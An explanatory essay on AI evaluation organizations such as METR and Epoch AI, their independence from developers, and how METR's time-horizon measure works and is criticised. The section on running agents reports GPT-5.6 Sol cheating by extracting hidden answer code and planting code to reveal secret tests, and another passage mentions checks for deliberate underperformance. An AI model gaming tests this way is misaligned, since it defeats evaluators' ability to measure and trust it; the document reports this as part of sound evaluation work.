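# Public-interest research by AI evaluation organizations

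## What do AI evaluators publish on their own account?

AI evaluators are organizations that measure what AI models can do or how risky they are. They are separate from AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the models. Evaluators include nonprofits, government institutes and businesses. They do much of their work by arrangement with a developer, but they also publish research that no developer asked for, including some of the best-known figures on how fast AI is advancing.

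The arranged work is mostly pre-deployment testing, in which an evaluator examines a model before its release. The evaluator usually tests an agent, which is a model placed in software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Asked why a program crashes, a chatbot will offer a guess, but an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. The evaluator connects the unreleased model to such software, tries it on a few tasks, then gives it a large batch and checks the results for cheating. The evaluator may also want to examine the model's reasoning and question its developer. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it used an AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. According to METR's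 *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

The first of three things the developer controls is access, since outsiders can't run an unreleased model until the developer lets them. This applies to governments too. The US AI Safety Institute secured early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by signing agreements with them in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

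METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions earlier arrangements under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. Under a scheme that Anthropic announced in October 2026, evaluators on the lowest of three tiers still need its approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

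The last is payment, which can be money or free use of the developer's models. METR refuses money but accepts what it calls significant amounts of free use.

Own-initiative research is work in which the evaluator chooses the question and the method, and decides whether and when to publish. No developer commissions the work or has to approve it. The study can still run on a developer's model, even on free credits.

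### METR, Epoch AI and others

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing tests for AI, and partly because she expected to be a more effective critic from outside. Her project began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became independent as METR in December 2023. It had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* appeared in March 2024, and about 30 when The Indian Express described it in April 2026. METR is funded by donations, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it raised $71 million in six months of 2026. Its best-known product is a chart of how long a task AI agents can complete. It also runs trials of whether AI makes programmers faster,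 and it assesses particular models and, increasingly, developers' own claims about risk.

Epoch AI started in 2022 to collect and organize data on AI models. It tracks the computing power used for AI, the data centers that supply it and models' test results. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million, according to its annual account (Epoch AI, 2026). That year it published 38 short data analyses and 40 issues of a newsletter. Although it is a research nonprofit, it also works as a consultancy, and it carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations that year, some of them for AI developers. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that the organization is neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society and makes no official policy recommendations. METR is more specific about its concerns, citing in its mission statement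 the possibility that humanity loses control of AI systems.

Many of Epoch's figures rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so that models can be compared. If one model solves 10 of 50 mathematics problems and another solves 25, the second is better at that kind of problem, but the scores don't measure how much better it is at anything else. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reading-comprehension benchmark on which language models had passed human performance by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Somebody then writes a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be directly compared with the old ones. METR's chart and Epoch's index of capabilities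 are both attempts to plot progress as a continuous line even though individual tests become saturated.

METR has funded a joint project with Epoch to build a benchmark of long software tasks, and Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch listed in January 2026 as one of its four board members, is now on METR's technical staff. These ties are relevant when citing one organization as confirmation of the other.

Sevilla names three organizations that do work similar to Epoch's, though he thinks none of them is quite the right comparison. Our World in Data collects and publishes data on important global trends, Stanford's AI Index compiles data on AI every year, and Artificial Analysis is an independent company that benchmarks and analyses AI. An Epoch co-founder left to set up Apollo Research, which works on evaluations and on whether models might scheme against their users. There are now enough of these organizations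 that METR helped launch an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, in the winter of 2025–26 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

### What the work needs from developers

Some of this research needs no cooperation from an AI developer, including METR's randomized trials with programmers. In these trials, chance decides which tasks a programmer may use AI for. If programmers chose for themselves, they would probably use AI where they expected it to help, and the comparison would partly measure their choices. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so any large difference in the time they take is likely to come from the AI. In the trial METR published in 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, according to The Indian Express. METR needed only willing programmers and AI tools that were already on the market. Surveys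 require even less. METR's *Featured Research* lists a survey of 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work due to AI, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure.

Public records are another source that developers do not control. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much computing power a data center will have, how much electricity it will use and when it will be ready. This can work even if the company declines to discuss the data center, because the building is hard to hide.

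Other work needs a model, but only one that the developer has already released. The main example is METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025 and found that time horizons had been growing exponentially.

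A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large. If *d* is the doubling time and *h*₀ the value at the start, the value after a time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon doubles four times in 28 months and reaches 16 hours. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to the more recent estimates, it doubles seven times in the same period and reaches 128 hours. A seemingly modest difference in doubling time therefore leads to very different forecasts of where AI will be in two or three years. METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

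The points on the line are less exact than they look. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have affected it. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, and extended so much further above the estimate than below it, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to establish an upper limit.

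Besides extending this chart, METR has run other studies on released models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. It then had six AI models work on the same problem and estimated the budget up to which each model was the cheaper way to get an improvement. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest round of capability evaluations, also of public models.

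Little of the research that evaluators do with inside access is entirely their own initiative. In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw internal test scores and data on training, and it interviewed staff. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had invited METR to check a claim in Anthropic's own risk report. According to Rodriguez, METR also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, which was one of METR's main ones. METR made its own judgment, but the question came from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had a say in how much of the answer the public could check.

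The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 comes closer to the definition. METR ran it as a pilot with several companies. None of them had the right to approve the industry-level publication, but each could redact its own non-public information and could drop out without a public announcement. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Two cases that strain the definition

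FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is Epoch's best-known work, and OpenAI commissioned it. Epoch says it took the job to improve public understanding of what AI can do, the same reason it gives for its unpaid work. But OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch concedes that this lowered confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. Epoch also revealed that OpenAI was paying only to contributing mathematicians who explicitly asked, which it now calls a mistake. It has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give developers equal access to them.

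By the definition, FrontierMath is commissioned work, even though Epoch had good reasons for doing it. Epoch's later uses of the benchmark can still be independent. When Epoch decides to run a released model on FrontierMath and posts the score on its public dashboard, no developer has commissioned that measurement, although one developer has seen the problems. Similarly, Google DeepMind commissioned the paper that developed a method for combining results from different benchmarks, and Epoch then independently launched the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. It therefore makes more sense to classify each publication separately than to ask whether Epoch as a whole is independent.

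The other case concerns timing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, before its release. METR added the model's time horizon to its public chart on 19 November 2025. Company involvement is common. Of the fifteen reports on particular models in METR's list, twelve are labeled "Partnership". The three with no company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

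A time horizon that METR measures under such a partnership still counts as own-initiative research. METR chooses the question and the method, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out its standing rule of publishing once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Under this rule, the developer's release date determines the earliest METR can publish, but the developer has no say over the number. Early access only brings the result forward, since METR could have produced much the same figure by waiting for the release and then running its evaluation, which typically takes at least one or two weeks. The rest of a pre-deployment assessment is harder to count as own-initiative research, because METR could not have obtained OpenAI's answers to its checklist by waiting.

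But the rule applies only to models that become public. In 2026, METR saw test scores at Anthropic that included those of three internal models which, according to Rodriguez, were better than any the public had seen. METR has not promised to publish time horizons for such models, and what outsiders learn about them depends on what the developer agrees to show and then leaves unredacted.

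## How does METR measure a time horizon?

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, times the people, and records which tasks each agent completes. It uses these results to estimate each model's 50% time horizon. METR described the method in a March 2025 paper, whose lead authors are Thomas Kwa and Ben West, and has since applied it to more tasks and newer models.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though many people take it to mean that the model can work unattended for that long. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's answers to common questions, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. An agent might finish a four-hour task in 40 minutes. Running all night on a task that a person could do in 20 minutes would not lengthen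 an agent's horizon. METR doesn't report how long agents take, since that depends heavily on the setup and on which company runs the model.

METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labor must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one and finish within the hour. METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

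### The tasks

The paper used 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, the agent has to recover as much as possible of the performance of a language model whose internal table of words has been scrambled. METR wrote the remaining 66 tasks for the paper and called them software atomic actions, or SWAA. These are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds.

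| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

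METR needed the very short tasks to extend its record back to 2019. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute, so METR could not have told them apart with a test that started at one minute. METR's staff wrote the short tasks before seeing how any AI performed on them, to avoid biasing the result. Few tasks fall between the longest of these and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at around four minutes, and METR concedes that it can't measure horizons well in that gap.

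A typical HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR tries to choose tasks that a competent outsider can start from the instructions, without knowing a project's history. It keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

### The human baselines

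METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to find out how long the tasks take people. It calls the people who make these attempts "baseliners". For the longer tasks, they were outside professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other baseliners.

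METR handled the other two sources, SWAA and RE-Bench, differently. Its normal setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each measured time, which is too much for a two-second task, so METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application built for them. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore set the length of these tasks at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours.

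If several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is the square root of four, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times tend to include a few very long ones, which pull up an ordinary average, and METR found that the geometric mean predicted the performance of AI models better. According to METR's note on limitations, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

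METR used only the baseliners' successful attempts, which on HCAST and RE-Bench were 286 out of 558. It was reasonable to discard the rest, because people gave up when they were bored or lacked the right expertise, and the bonuses made it profitable to abandon a hard task for an easier one. But some of those who failed would have succeeded after a long time, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which often fewer than half of the baseliners completed. METR thinks it may therefore be underestimating the models.

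METR shows the size of the problem by applying its method to the baseliners themselves, as though they were an AI model. Their 50% horizon is about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, this would mean that AI models overtook skilled professionals during 2025. METR considers the figure artificially low, which seems right given how it paid the baseliners.

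METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the length of those tasks. In a post on the statistics behind the chart, METR (2026) tried to estimate the error in the human times. About 80% of single baselines were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task listed at two hours might easily be a one-hour or a four-hour task.

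### Running the agents

For the paper, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Most of the models ran in basic software that executed each command the model wrote and returned the output, until the model submitted an answer or reached a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools in this setup, so METR gave it software that generated six possible commands at each step, had the model rate them, and executed the highest-rated one.

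METR develops this software on separate practice tasks to avoid tailoring it to the real ones. It spent only two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of the two models that received the most attention, and it describes its results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

METR then scores every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. Others produce a score on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold receives no credit. METR also tried giving partial credit, which raised the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. It rejected this method as too generous to recent models, because averaging half credit is easier than matching human performance half the time.

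Models sometimes succeed at a task by cheating, which METR (2026), in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. METR's staff, AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and then several human reviewers examine those runs and change the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough text budget. It currently runs each model six times on each task, which makes over a thousand runs per model.

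Cheating hardly affected the time horizons of early models. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard software, and the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected the cheating and scored those runs. So a measurement that is automatic in principle now depends on reviewers' judgment.

### The formula

To combine each task's human time with each model's success rate on it, METR borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams. An exam board that uses these methods estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, describes METR's method as an application of the same techniques, with human time as additional information.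 METR takes the difficulty of a task directly from the human time and estimates only the ability of the model. This has the advantage of expressing ability in minutes and hours, and it also means that a model's horizon doesn't change when METR tests other models.

The formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the human time for that task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, in the same unit as *t*. The expression exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Base-2 logarithms measure doublings, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, and it is negative if the task is longer than the horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the difference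 is zero, exp(0) is 1, and *p* is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

For example, a model might have a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. The predicted rate is about 65% for a 2-hour task, 35% for an 8-hour task, and 23% for a 16-hour task, which is two doublings above the horizon. Because the curve falls gradually, the model is expected to fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones.

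The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, and the formula gives that ratio when *β* times the number of doublings equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. For the models in the paper, too, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. (METR's own post uses natural logarithms, and the *β* for this same curve is then about 0.87.)

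Both horizons come from one curve, so they aren't independent. METR explains in its note on limitations that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter. Horizons at 99% can't be measured, because that would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

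### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make a model's actual results as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ *w* × (*s* × log *p* + (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*))

where the sum runs over all tasks, *s* is the share of runs on a task in which the model succeeded, *p* is the probability from the formula above, and *w* is the weight of the task. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes severely. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success and the model fails, the penalty is 0.69. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model fails, it is 6.9, or ten times as much.

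METR weights the tasks because HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks. One family consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make some of the others. METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, twice that of a family of four. Without weights, the larger family would count four times as much.

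The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is mostly true of METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in the average success rate of all METR's models (*R*² of about 0.83). Individual tasks can still be far from the curve. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of completing a two-hour task is therefore much more informative about a large set of such tasks than about any particular one.

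### From horizons to a trend

Each model now becomes a point on a chart, with its release date along the bottom and its horizon up the side. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date)

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, and 1/*b* is the doubling time. For the 2025 paper, METR plotted the horizons of the leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. These ranged from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. At that rate it grows about 3.3-fold a year. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days.

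This was the paper's main finding, and it held up in the checks METR made at the time. An exponential curve fitted the points far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Horizons at an 80% success rate were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. METR had begun with only nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. It then added older models and very short tasks, and the longer record broadly confirmed the first result. Models from 2024 alone seemed to be improving faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months for that year, but there were too few models to rule out chance.

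METR has always trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon, and the slope matters more for forecasting. The paper illustrates this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, which METR takes to be 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would come 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

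### Where the intervals come from

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a procedure called the bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would have changed if METR had happened to use somewhat different tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the existing ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks within each family and the runs on each task, then fits the curve again. METR repeated this 10,000 times for the paper. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In an example from METR's note, Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

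Errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the models look better than they should, and the trend line moves up without becoming much steeper, so the doubling time can be fairly precise even though the individual horizons are not. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the published interval doesn't account for errors in those times.

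Resampling the tasks in this way produces much wider intervals when a model solves nearly all the long tasks. Suppose a model fails consistently on only two very long tasks. Some random draws will leave out both, leaving almost no data to show where the model's success rate drops, so the fitted curve can stay high far beyond the longest task. These draws produce extremely long horizons, which raise the upper limit of the interval. The lower limit moves less because the model succeeds on many shorter tasks.

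Near the end of the range, even the central estimate depends on results that ought to be irrelevant, such as failures on very easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed such tasks. METR's post on the statistics recalculates the horizon as if the model had succeeded at everything under 15 minutes. This imaginary model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Curve fitting heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a few failures on easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

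The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks. METR (2026) reports that increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, in the enlarged task set TH1.1, reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But timing people on such tasks is expensive, and METR had human baselines for only five of the 31. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. In METR's capability update of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

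## What does the time-horizon chart say about real work?

When METR announced the chart in March 2025, it wrote that capabilities were clearly rising very fast in some sense, but that it was unclear what this meant for the real world. The models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. Critics have since questioned the tasks, the people METR timed on them, and the use of minutes to measure difficulty. METR accepts much of this criticism, and developers have begun to publish figures from their own workplaces that allow a rough comparison.

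### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

One of METR's longer tasks is to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when the payments arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical post by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, cites the task as an example of how good METR's problems are. In a real company, though, customers would be using the payment system while the programmer worked on it, a colleague might be changing another part, and a mistake could charge someone twice. METR's agent works alone from a 3,000-word specification and can fix its errors before submitting its work.

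METR's 2025 paper describes five differences between its tasks and real work, and Nathan Witkin begins his argument in *Against the METR graph* with them. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgments of value. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

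METR divided these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and rated every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model completed more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself says the messier tasks are more like real work. But the figure covers models released up to early 2025, the best of which had a time horizon of about an hour. It may also partly reflect task length, if the messier tasks take longer. A program graded the messy tasks too, so they still differ from real work.

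METR largely agrees. On the page with the chart, it calls its tasks much cleaner than economically valuable work and confirms that agents did worse on the messier tasks. It gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no algorithm can score.

METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This may be because an automatic test checks whether code gives the right answers, while someone deciding whether to add the code to a shared project also has to ask whether other people can read it, whether it is documented and whether it will break something the tests don't cover. An agent's code can pass the test and still need an hour of cleanup by a colleague. I think this is the strongest evidence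 against treating a time horizon as an amount of finished work.

Witkin also objects that some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used for the chart. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination, meaning that they appeared in a model's training data. But he counted families, which vary in size, so the share of tasks could be quite different. A public solution also doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Still, memorized answers would inflate some scores and not others, and readers couldn't tell from the chart which scores were affected.

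### The people METR timed

Witkin considers the human times a much worse problem than the tasks. METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. For HCAST, 140 baseliners each attempted about four tasks, and the chart ended up with around three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from three people in one social circle to software engineers at large.

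METR says it wanted skilled professionals, and it doesn't claim to have timed average engineers. It also says that the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. This answers part of the objection, but three people are a small sample of skilled professionals too.

With three attempts per task, some tasks will look too long and others too short, but these errors mostly cancel out over a hundred or more tasks. Recruiting through friends and colleagues could instead push all the times in the same direction. That would shift every horizon but not change the doubling time, unless the bias grew or shrank with task length, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) names this as the one bias he couldn't test.

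Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Their base pay was $50 to $100 an hour, but the bonuses he describes gave them a strong reason to work fast. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received their full rate multiplied by that average. For someone earning $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average, being fastest was worth an extra $400. To earn that much by working slowly, they would have had to spend four more hours on the task. Someone who knew they had no chance of being fastest might still have taken their time, so hourly pay could have lengthened some of the baselines, but it seems unlikely to have lengthened them many times over.

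### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

Marcus and Davis think that METR chose the wrong unit. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on what they know, what tools they have and how often they have answered similar questions. METR's chart put GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes. Marcus and Davis suspect that one could assemble two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. They ask where songwriting would go on the chart, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

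METR defends the measure by saying that human completion time predicts which of its tasks a model will complete. Its explanation is that agents seem to have more trouble carrying out a long series of actions than with any single step. If an agent has a small chance of going wrong at each step, it is more likely to fail at a task with more steps. This explanation fits debugging a program but not writing a song, because a songwriter may spend the extra years rejecting verses.

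METR's revision of its own tasks partly tests how arbitrary the figures are. In January 2026, according to its announcement of TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So Marcus and Davis are right that the numbers depend on the choice of tasks, though these changes are all much smaller than the fortyfold difference between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. This was a weak test, however, because METR kept most of the old tasks and took all the new ones from HCAST.

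METR's view of how horizons differ across kinds of work is closer to its critics' view than one might expect. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Marcus and Davis conclude that the chart is useless for prediction, which I think goes too far. If the horizon on well-specified software tasks has doubled at a steady rate for years, that is some reason to expect AI to become able to do longer software tasks, but very little reason to expect anything in particular about songs or about one specific problem that someone wants solved.

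They also dislike that a horizon combines duration with accuracy. A horizon of 1.7 hours for OpenAI's o3 doesn't mean that it can do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours, and the chart doesn't show which tasks it will fail. METR agrees with both points. It defends the choice of 50% by saying that horizons at 80% reliability follow a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher levels.

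That may be right about the trend, but the level also matters to anyone hoping to use the model. A 50% success rate is good enough if you can tell at once whether the result is right and try again if it isn't, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It's a poor rate for preparing tax returns, because somebody would have to redo the work to find the errors.

### Newcomers and insiders

METR says its task times probably overestimate how long the work would take someone who does it every day, because its baseliners had never seen the projects they worked on. Someone who already knows the project might remember where the fault usually is and go straight to it. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

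Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the difference could be as much as tenfold, in which case an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about 48 minutes of an experienced employee's time. Companies mostly employ people who know their own systems, so the correction needed before applying the chart to jobs would be large.

METR had a good reason to leave out the context, since the comparison is fair when neither the person nor the agent knows the project. In an office, the agent starts at a disadvantage, and somebody has to write down what everyone there already knows. An engineer who could fix a fault in half an hour may not save much time by spending 20 minutes explaining it to an agent. This disadvantage would shrink if agents could learn a company's systems by reading its code and documents, but METR's self-contained tasks can't show whether they do.

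### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results based on TH2, METR's latest set of tasks. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

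The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

Faisal gives no interval for the work-week figure, and it's unwise to treat it as exact. After METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Lee quoted METR's David Rein insisting that METR means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy. If METR had to estimate the lengths of most of the new tasks, as it did for the longest ones in TH1.1, the top of the chart will depend heavily on those estimates.

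METR also gave models judgment tasks, which an expert has to score because a program can't. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This task suits METR, whose staff design evaluations themselves and can recognize a bad proposal. AI would also have to do this kind of work well to take over AI research, because researchers have to decide what is worth measuring.

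Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to the summary at the top of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two claims could both be true if a design can be just good enough to count as competent and still not be worth using, but neither article explains where METR set the bar. The accounts are at least consistent with models having improved over the year and still producing nothing that METR wanted to use.

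In another judgment task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR was already interested in this sort of reasoning and had included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks in its September 2026 pre-deployment evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

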